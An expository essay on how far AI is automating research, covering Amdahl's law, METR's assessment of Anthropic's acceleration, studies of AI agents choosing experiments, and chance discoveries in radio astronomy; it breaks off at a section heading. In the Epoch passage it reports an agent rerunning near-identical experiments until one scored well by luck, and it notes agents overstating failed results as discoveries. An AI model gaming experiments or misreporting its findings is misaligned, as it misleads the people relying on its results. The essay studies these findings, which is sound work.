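In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher Paul Humphreys sorted instruments by how they help. Some extend a sense people already have, as a telescope extends sight. Others convert one kind of signal into another, as a sonar display turns echoes into a picture. Still others detect things no human sense responds to, such as the spin of atomic nuclei. A person has to interpret what each of these instruments delivers. But Humphreys's main subject was the computer, which he thought extends people's mathematical powers much as instruments extend their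 senses. He concluded that human abilities no longer set the limits of scientific knowledge.

Machines were doing some scientific reasoning long before today's AI, for example in crystallography. To locate the atoms in a crystal, a crystallographer needs to know both the strength of each diffracted wave and its phase, meaning where its crests fall. Detectors record only the strength. For decades crystallographers guessed a structure, calculated the pattern it would produce and compared that with the photograph. In the 1950s Jerome Karle and Herbert Hauptman developed a way to calculate the phases from the strengths, for which they received the 1985 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and computers eventually made the calculation routine for small molecules. Software had taken over some of the hardest reasoning in the field, but it could do only that one kind of inference, and people still chose the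 molecules and designed the synchrotrons. AI is new mainly because the same model can work on one stage of research after another.

Philosophers disagree about what to call such a system. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), Eamon Duede asked what entitles scientists to rely on deep learning. Roughly, they rely on an instrument because they understand how it works, and on a human expert because the expert has relevant training and can give reasons. Duede argues that neither justification applies to a neural network, although it resembles both an instrument and an expert. His question is about trust, whereas the pace of research depends less on what the system is called than on how many stages of research it can take over and how long those stages used to take.

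### Speeding up part of a process

Suppose a tool makes part of a project s times as fast, and that this part used to take a fraction f of the total time. If the whole project used to take one year, it now takes (1−f) + f/s years. The overall speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1−f) + f/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If f is 0.8 and s is 10, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 years, so it goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if the accelerated part took no time, the other 0.2 years would remain, so no value of s gives a speed-up of more than 5.

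| Share of the time that the tool speeds up (f) | Overall speed-up if s = 10 | Overall speed-up if s = 100 | Ceiling for any s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |

Instruments generally belong near the top of the table. If astronomers spend a fifth of a project observing, a telescope that gathers light ten times as fast shortens the project by less than a fifth, and one that gathers it a hundred times as fast shortens it only slightly more. The remaining time goes on interpretation, theory and design, so getting more out of better instruments required more scientists to do that work.

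The formula undervalues instruments in one respect, because it only compares two ways of doing the same work. Galileo's telescope showed him moons that he could not have seen without it, however long he looked. A better instrument can open a new field as well as speed up an existing one. But once the field is open, progress is again limited by how fast the people in it can work.

AI could move research down the table. The ceiling on the speed-up is 1/(1−f), so it doubles every time the remaining human share halves. It rises from 1 to 2 when AI takes over the first half of the work, and from 50 to 100 when AI's share goes from 98% to 99%. AI could therefore do most of the work for years with only a modest effect on the overall pace, then have a large effect as it takes over the last few per cent. A large effect also requires the AI to be fast. If s is only 10, going from 98% to 99% raises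 the actual speed-up from 8.5 to 9.2.

The ceiling can be higher than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, and researchers can change the mix. If experiments become easy to run, they can run twenty instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, accounts for this with σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The ceiling becomes (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)). For f = 0.8, the ceiling is 5 when σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law, because tasks can't replace one another. It rises to about 62 at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 and about 13,000 at the top of his range, 0.83.

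These limits assume unlimited AI labour, so nobody would reach them. They also span a very wide range, and the central value comes from a general model of AI automation, so it is weak evidence about laboratory research. The work left to humans does slow research down, but nobody knows σ well enough to say what the limit is.

### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then spent two years copying short pieces of code from chatbots. They next began using agents that could edit whole files. Current agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

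Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research. A commenter on an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa considers engineers who used to spend half their time on things other than code. If those things are strictly necessary, even instant coding can only double the engineers' useful output. By the same reasoning, useful output could increase eightfold only if coding had filled at least seven-eighths of their time. That seems high, so much of the new code is probably work that nobody would have bothered with when coding took longer. Some of it may still be useful. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some ideas once went untested because coding them would have taken a day or two, and that the staff now test many more.

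Measuring f directly would require a list of everything researchers do, with how long each task takes and how much of it AI can do. Anthropic has made such a list. Tadepalli describes a study by Favaro and Wright that divides the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by staff time and rates how automated it is. The company has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks remain to be automated.

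According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reports in its assessment of Anthropic that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions, fully by itself, to the most important parts of model training. But researchers at the company described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

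From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied data on headcount, AI use and training computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which also includes benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

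The published estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

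Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including unreleased models makes a lasting change more plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, with all developers' models. It suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

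Based on all the evidence, including some that METR could not publish, most of its team settled on an estimate of about two, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, but weaker evidence about open-ended research, where the hard part may be deciding what to try next.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR estimates AI's share at 80% but calls this figure substantially uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert the 80% figure into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

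Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves fitted to four measures of AI performance. Three of the measures accelerated in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the trend became two to three times as steep. AI tools were doing little research at the time, so most of that acceleration must have come from the new method. A further improvement in methods could cause another acceleration, and a benchmark curve would look much the same whether people or AI systems had found the improvement.

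Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a different objection. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, a sensible company will buy more compute to test them. Once he counts this extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. His objection is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments are a separate use of chips. The disagreement is partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, it is reasonable to credit AI with the result. But Tadepalli's accounting is better for judging whether progress could speed up with a fixed stock of chips, because it leaves the extra chips' contribution out of AI's share.

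Outsiders can't settle the matter because METR's report is redacted, which Anthropic said was to remove information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a reader would need to judge the 80%. Anthropic's public account was also more cautious than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

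METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August report that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, the average answer from Anthropic staff was that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

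Yet researchers can gain a lot while the company gains much less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. She is at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra notes that capability depends on both algorithms and training computation, so if computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. She assumes that research labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times the labour.

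A tenfold gain in labour is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported, but Cotra says that substantially more or less is plausible, and the square root in her model is an assumption. Amdahl's law gives the same doubling if people's own work used to fill 55% of the time and is now twelve times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. In that case, even infinitely fast researchers could only bring the company to 2.2 times its old pace. In Cotra's model, by contrast, another tenfold gain in labour would roughly triple the rate of algorithmic progress again, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. METR's published evidence isn't enough to tell which model is more accurate, since Anthropic removed the discussion of bottlenecks.

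### Google DeepMind's steady curve

In the same month that METR finished its work, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (covered by Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

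The report counts changes, but the formula requires shares of time. A change that takes a programmer five minutes instead of a day still counts as one that needed a person, so AI could be doing more than 12% of the work. Even so, 88% of the changes needed a person, and the human part of each can delay the rest.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term in its looser sense and links it to faster releases.

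The two statements may both be right. If ideas get harder to find, AI's help might be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise slow down. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster. But the October report should count for more, because it describes a measured trend, while the interview remark about a "major factor" includes no number. The contrast with Anthropic may also be real, since companies use AI differently and METR's lower estimate for all developers suggests that the doubling at Anthropic isn't typical of the industry.

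### Many weak researchers or one strong one

A company that can run one AI researcher can run thousands of copies. In the models in the previous section, research labour is a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. In Tadepalli's example, this means that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, with good reason.

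Ten radio dishes pointed at the same galaxy collect ten times as much signal as one, but they reveal no finer detail unless engineers combine the signals with their timing aligned. Similarly, adding researchers increases the amount of work done without necessarily making harder work possible. Cotra makes the related point that one person working ten times as fast would get more done than a team of ten, because the team loses time to coordination. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched its recent speed-up by hiring more people, no matter how many.

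Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can do. This measure concerns the computing power needed to run a model, unlike algorithmic efficiency, which concerns the computing power needed to train one. More AI researchers can run on the same chips as efficiency rises, and they can do more kinds of work as capability rises.

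Software-only acceleration requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes almost unlimited on some tasks, but people still have to do the others, which holds research back. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. When productivity rises sharply in one activity, the activities that lag come to make up most of the total cost. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour and the total amount of AI labour hardly grows.

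The model turns these two requirements into ratios, each of which must exceed one:

- The *efficiency return* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
- The *capability return* is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, divided by (1−σ) times the growth rate of research effort.

The efficiency return is Eth and Davidson's return to research, applied to the cost of running models. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, while research effort, measured by staff numbers, grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the continuous growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of research effort (0.86) gives an efficiency return of 1.07. This is barely above the threshold, and the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

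Capability is harder to measure, because nobody outside the companies has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. He combines this trend with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite and finds that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Some of this progress would stop if hardware were fixed, so he attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

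Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations to see how often both conditions hold, drawing each input from its plausible range. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded one. In another 37% only capability improved fast enough, and in 7% only efficiency did. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of software-only acceleration, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations also leave out any shortage of experimental compute.

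Uncertainty about efficiency growth affects the result most. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The most relevant estimate of this growth comes from the prices of a few openly available models over a short period, so better data could change the result substantially in either direction.

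The capability estimate may be less reliable than its margin above the threshold suggests. After a year of progress at the full observed rate, including growth in hardware, only about 8% of the work that AI couldn't do at the start would still be beyond it. That is hard to reconcile with METR's account of what AI still can't do alone at Anthropic, or with the human role in 88% of Google's code changes. The method treats a task's length as its difficulty and generalizes from 96 test tasks, mostly in software, to all of AI research. But some of the hardest parts of research take little time. Deciding to drop a project can take a minute, and a model that can write code for a week may still decide badly. If such decisions take longer to automate than their length implies, the human-only share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates, and capability could be the bottleneck after all.

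Within a single task, quantity can still substitute for quality in the model. An AI that does a job superbly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. This is reasonable for writing a test program, since a company can run several attempts and keep one that works. It is less reasonable for research judgement, where somebody has to recognise the best attempt. METR's experiment on training a small language model gives this doubt some support, because the AI agents' progress levelled off and the human contributors' did not. More spending on AI could not make up for what the agents lacked, at least with the models METR tested.

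## Who chooses the research question

In December 1995 Robert Williams, who directed the institute that runs the Hubble Space Telescope, pointed the telescope at an almost empty patch of sky for ten days. He wanted to see what galaxies looked like when the universe was young. Some colleagues advised against it, including the astrophysicist John Bahcall, who had calculated that very long exposures would reveal few new galaxies. The picture showed about 3,000 galaxies, many fainter than anything astronomers had seen.

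Research involves three levels of choice, and here people made all of them. The *goal* was to learn about young galaxies. The *approach* was to look at one spot for days instead of many spots briefly. At the lowest level, Williams's team chose each *next experiment*, in this case a colour filter and an exposure time. Hubble did influence these choices, because no earlier telescope could have taken the picture, so no earlier director had reason to consider it.

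Some instruments make some of the lowest-level choices themselves. NASA's Swift satellite, in orbit since 2004, turns towards a new gamma-ray burst within a minute or two, before anyone on the ground can react. But people decided that bursts were worth interrupting other observations for, and wrote the rule that Swift follows.

Research can go faster when people make fewer of the detailed choices, because any work left to humans limits the overall speed-up. An AI system can't get far ahead of a person who has to approve every experiment, but it can work for weeks on a single instruction if it needs only a goal.

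### A robot biologist and software that designs detectors

Two machines come closer to choosing their own research questions. The first is Adam, a robot that Ross King's group built at Aberystwyth University and described in *The Automation of Science* (King et al., 2009). Adam studied yeast, whose cells use enzymes to speed up chemical reactions. For some reactions, biologists knew that yeast must have an enzyme but not which gene carried the instructions for it. Adam looked up genes that do the same job in other species and proposed similar yeast genes as candidates. It then grew strains that each lacked one candidate gene, with and without extra nutrients, and checked whether their growth changed as predicted. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the growth data supported 12 hypotheses that had no previous evidence.

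*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), an earlier paper from King's group, explained how a machine can choose an experiment. The group's system favoured tests that would eliminate the most hypotheses for the least money. This strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest test and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. People given the same task did about as well as the system.

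Adam chose its own experiments and, within narrow limits, which genes to suspect. People chose the goal, supplied a model of yeast chemistry and restricted the robot to growth experiments, so it could not have decided that another kind of measurement would work better. It also relied on what people had written down. Strong evidence for six of its 20 hypotheses was already in the literature but missing from its database.

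The other example is software that designs instruments. A gravitational-wave detector splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two long arms and compares them when they return, because a passing wave stretches one arm relative to the other. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) let a program search through arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts, and it found layouts that no human designer had proposed. In simulation, the best of them increased the volume of space in which a detector could observe events by up to 50 times, which corresponds to a range 3.7 times as long.

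Here software chose the approach, and did so better than experts. The physicists still chose the goal by specifying which signals the detector should pick up, and they supplied the list of parts and the simulator. Afterwards they studied the winning designs to find out why they worked.

Instruments such as telescopes and centrifuges don't make choices, but software can choose an experiment, or even a design, if people have given it a way to compare the options. Adam could calculate how many hypotheses a test would eliminate, and the detector program could calculate a design's sensitivity. Neither could evaluate whether yeast enzymes or gravitational waves were worth studying.

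### Choosing an approach when there is a score

AI companies already divide up the choices in a similar way. OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train a smaller model called Luna. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, when developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded request. Sol then had to find suitable training settings, pick the chips, start the run and check that it was working. At Anthropic, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

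The best evidence that AI can choose good approaches comes from work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported on Anthropic's alignment blog that AI agents had tried to reduce ten known failures, such as deception, in small models. People chose the failures and the tests that measured them. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and used the results to decide what to try next. Their best methods reduced all ten failures and worked on a separate benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

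Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI agents with 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. On deception, the agents closed 85% of what the paper calls the safety gap, and the humans closed 20%. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

The contest was unequal because the agents could keep testing long after eight hours of human work would have run out. The result shows that quick tests can make up for a lot of bad ideas, and that on problems like these a person's choice of starting point adds little. It doesn't show that a typical idea from an agent is better than one from a researcher. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a similar result, with agents beating human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model when only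 a weaker one is available to supervise it.

### Inventing a training method

A score is not always enough. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI experiment in which agents had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. They compared the agents' results with those of a method that human researchers had published too recently for the models to have seen.

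That method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model that learns by solving programming problems usually gets a single score for each attempt, such as pass or fail. The score doesn't show which part of a long answer went wrong, but a failed program often produces an error message too. The human researchers' method uses this message to work out what the model would have done differently if it had known about the error, then trains the model to do that from the start.

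Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip) to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and cut off their internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training down, and some of its improvement came from rerunning nearly identical experiments until one scored well by luck. Correcting for both, Owen and Bye lowered Sol's figure to 15%, which apparently came from copying older methods. Epoch AI puts Fable 5 at 2%, effectively no improvement.

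Poor ideas were only part of the problem. Epoch also tested two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, but still fell short of it. Fable 5.1 started with the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments, even though the method works. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

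A negative result can mean that either the idea or the test is wrong. John Blewett found no radiation from the electrons at Schenectady because he looked at the wrong frequencies, though the theory behind his search was sound. Knowing when to distrust a failed experiment is part of research judgement, and Fable 5.1 lacked it on this occasion.

The comparison also disadvantages the agents. Epoch picked a human method that had already succeeded, and nobody knows how many human teams would have found something as good with 3,000 GPU-hours. Teams that failed would have had little to publish. Fable 5 may also have underperformed because Anthropic deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The 15% and 2% are good evidence that these two models could not reliably produce a new method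 on demand, but don't measure how far the models were behind a typical researcher.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had an agent write its own paper on each question. One was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by editing the model's parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for analysing tables becomes less accurate on new data. Those researchers worded the questions without hinting at promising answers, and later graded the results.

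Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including renting chips and repairing crashed machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

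The agents' first ideas were good, and the researchers recognised them as close to their own, but problems came later. The agent working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours on the basis of small tests. It then spent the rest of its time writing a paper arguing that a whole class of solutions could not work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called "a huge leap".

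The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither went back to look for a better approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

That unspent money is more informative than the grades. Few people could write a good NeurIPS paper in six days, and the original work had taken months. But a researcher with a weak result, repeated warnings and half the budget left would probably have tried something else. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

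The study has clear weaknesses. It covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own answers for comparison. Some of the organisers acknowledge that they have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is close. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent that found nothing had a reason to present its failure as a discovery. Still, the agents' logs support the main finding independently of the grades, since they record when each agent stopped exploring.

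### Telling good proposals from bad

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested judgement separately from the ability to carry out a project. It gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The estimate for an experienced human was 77%.

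Guessing would score 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs it could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. The best model's result was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing.

People may not have done their best either. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model reasoned in very little text and could not search the web. A larger benchmark would reduce the role of luck. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions, enough to cut the margin of error from about ten percentage points to three.

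However, both benchmarks treat human opinion as the right answer. Anthropic explains that TASTE concentrates on pairs where people agree, because otherwise nobody could say which answer was correct. This makes the scores more consistent, but agreement doesn't show that the preferred project would have turned out better. Bahcall, an excellent judge of astronomy, was wrong about the Hubble picture. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points on TASTE every time it disagreed with them.

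Conference reviewers, whose scores SoundnessBench uses, often disagree. NeurIPS has run two experiments in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues summarise the results and report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

### Whether judgement will stay a human job

Many AI researchers expect coming up with ideas to be the last part of their work that AI takes over. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while a model trained on everything learns what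 is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise exceptional ideas in advance.

Two of the 25 disagreed, and thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would have trouble telling the good from the bad. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues supports their view, since the agents started with sensible hypotheses and then failed to sort them. If that view is right, people's lasting contribution would be judging ideas rather than coming up with them.

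Judgement may instead be a skill that people learn from seeing what works, and AI could learn it the same way. The most direct evidence comes from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), which took pairs of research ideas from published papers and tested whether language models could tell which idea in each pair had scored better on standard tests. Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. After training on 6,000 such pairs, a system that could also look up related papers was right 77% of the time. On a set of language-processing ideas, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts.

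So a model that starts near chance, as the best one did on TASTE, may still improve a lot with training. Human experts also had no natural advantage at this task. But the system learned from ideas that other people had already thought worth testing and publishing, and that quickly produced numerical results. It did not learn which questions matter, and no comparable list of 6,000 answers exists to teach it that.

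Reducing the compute each trial needs is another way to compensate for poor judgement. Suppose one idea in 20 works. Someone choosing at random needs 20 tests on average to find one that works, while a researcher whose choices work one time in five needs only five. Good judgement is then worth as much as four times the experimental compute. *TastyBench* argues this way for the importance of research taste, but the same arithmetic means that if each test needs a quarter of the compute, the random chooser can find a working idea with the compute the researcher previously needed.

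This helps explain why agents beat people at fixing known failures in small models, where each test was cheap and a score showed which method worked best. The explanation has limits, because the four studies also used different models, budgets and problems. Trying many methods stops working when each test requires a full-size training run, since no company can afford 20 of those to find one method that works. It also doesn't help when no measure identifies the best result, as with the agents that wrote papers on personality and alarms.

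None of the four studies can show that judgement is permanently human, because each tested particular models at one time, and a failure in 2026 is weak evidence of how models will perform in 2028. Repeating Epoch's experiment with each new generation of models, using a paper too recent for them to have seen, could show a trend. Adding a group of human researchers with the same chips and deadline would make the result much easier to interpret. For now, the evidence favours treating judgement as a skill wherever results come back quickly and can be scored. Chan and colleagues also point to situations in which AI is better than experts at predicting which ideas will succeed or which next step is worth taking. On open-ended questions, AI's judgement is clearly weak today, and there is much less evidence about how fast it can improve.

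None of the studies let the AI choose the goal. Even if an AI could suggest a sensible one, people may keep that choice because a company wants to decide what its models should be good at. This need not slow research much. In the X-ray case, the goal kept changing, from finding out what the rays were, to working out the structure of crystals, to building a brighter source, and each change required someone to see a new question. In the AI research loop, the goal can stay the same for years, because every generation of researchers wants a more capable model that costs less to train and run. People still have to decide what counts as more capable and revise the tests when they become too easy for the models. But they can do this far less often than they choose approaches, so human control over the goal slows AI research much less than a continuing need for human judgement about how to reach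 it.

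## The part played by chance discoveries

Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident, and the technician who first saw synchrotron light was looking for sparks. If every cycle of the instrument loop needs an accident like these, progress depends on luck, which more researchers and better planning can't supply on demand. AI research might depend on it too. Radio astronomy is a good test of this idea because two of the most famous accidental discoveries in science happened there.

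### Jansky's hiss

In 1928 Bell Telephone Laboratories hired the physicist Karl Jansky and asked him to study the noise that spoiled long-distance radio telephone calls. Kellermann and Bouton (2023), in *A New Window on the Universe*, reconstruct what happened from his work reports and his letters home. Jansky built a directional antenna, mounted it on a turntable, and picked up three kinds of static. Two came from thunderstorms, near and distant. The third was a faint, steady hiss whose direction moved round the compass once a day.

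In December 1931 the hiss followed the sun, so Jansky suspected the sun was its source. By 1 March the two were out of step by as much as an hour. He expected the drift to reverse after the summer solstice, but the gap kept growing by two hours a month. Melvin Skellett, a friend studying for a doctorate in astronomy, recognised the pattern. The stars return to the same place in the sky about four minutes earlier each day, which adds up to two hours a month. The hiss was coming from beyond the solar system, from the Milky Way.

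This was an accident only in the sense that Jansky wasn't doing astronomy. He was looking for sources of noise, had built an instrument to locate them, and kept working on the hiss for about a year. Bell's engineers already knew that a shortwave receiver was noisier with an antenna attached than with a resistor in its place, even without local interference. This was a hint of the effect, but nobody before Jansky had understood it.

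Astronomers showed little interest in Jansky's signal. Grote Reber, a young engineer, built the first radio telescope in 1937 with his own money. According to the theory of the time, the signal was heat radiation and should be stronger at higher frequencies, so Reber started there and found nothing. He detected it only after moving to a lower frequency. Physicists later worked out that it was synchrotron radiation, from fast electrons in the galaxy's magnetic fields. Jansky had picked it up about fifteen years before the group at Schenectady saw synchrotron radiation in their accelerator.

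### Penzias and Wilson's extra degrees

In 1963 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson began adapting another Bell antenna for astronomy. Engineers had built the 20-foot horn to receive signals bounced off a satellite. In *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation*, Wilson (1978) explains that he wanted to measure a faint halo of radio emission around our galaxy at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. They planned to observe first at 7.35 centimetres, where the halo should be too faint to detect, so finding nothing would show that the equipment worked.

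Radio astronomers express noise as the temperature of an object that would give off the same power. The atmosphere should have contributed 2.3 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and the antenna and ground another 1. Penzias and Wilson measured about 7.5 instead of 3.3. They checked their figure for the atmosphere, pointed their horn antenna at New York, and ruled out the galaxy and other known radio sources. The excess remained even after they removed the pigeons living in the horn, as Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon* recounts.

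The excess noise that Penzias and Wilson found had turned up at Bell before. A 1959 receiver was about 3 kelvins noisier than it should have been, and the engineer E. A. Ohm found an excess of 3.3 kelvins with the same horn antenna they used. Both figures were within experimental error, so nobody paid much attention. Penzias and Wilson couldn't dismiss theirs so easily, because they had added a switch that compared the antenna directly with a reference source in liquid helium.

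Penzias and Wilson still didn't know what they had found. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, 25 miles away, had calculated that a hot early universe would have left faint radiation everywhere in space. James Peebles, a member of the group, had sent an unpublished paper about it to several experts, including Bernard Burke of MIT, and Burke told Penzias about the Princeton work. Colleagues of the physicist George Gamow had made a similar prediction in the 1940s, but Penzias and Wilson hadn't heard of it.

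Luck probably brought the discovery of the cosmic microwave background forward by about a year. Dicke's group was already building an apparatus to look for the radiation, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. Robert W. Woodrow Wilson*, and published its own detection in early 1966. Jansky's accidental discovery of radio waves from the Milky Way mattered more, since nobody else was looking for them.

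### Microscopes that began with a calculation

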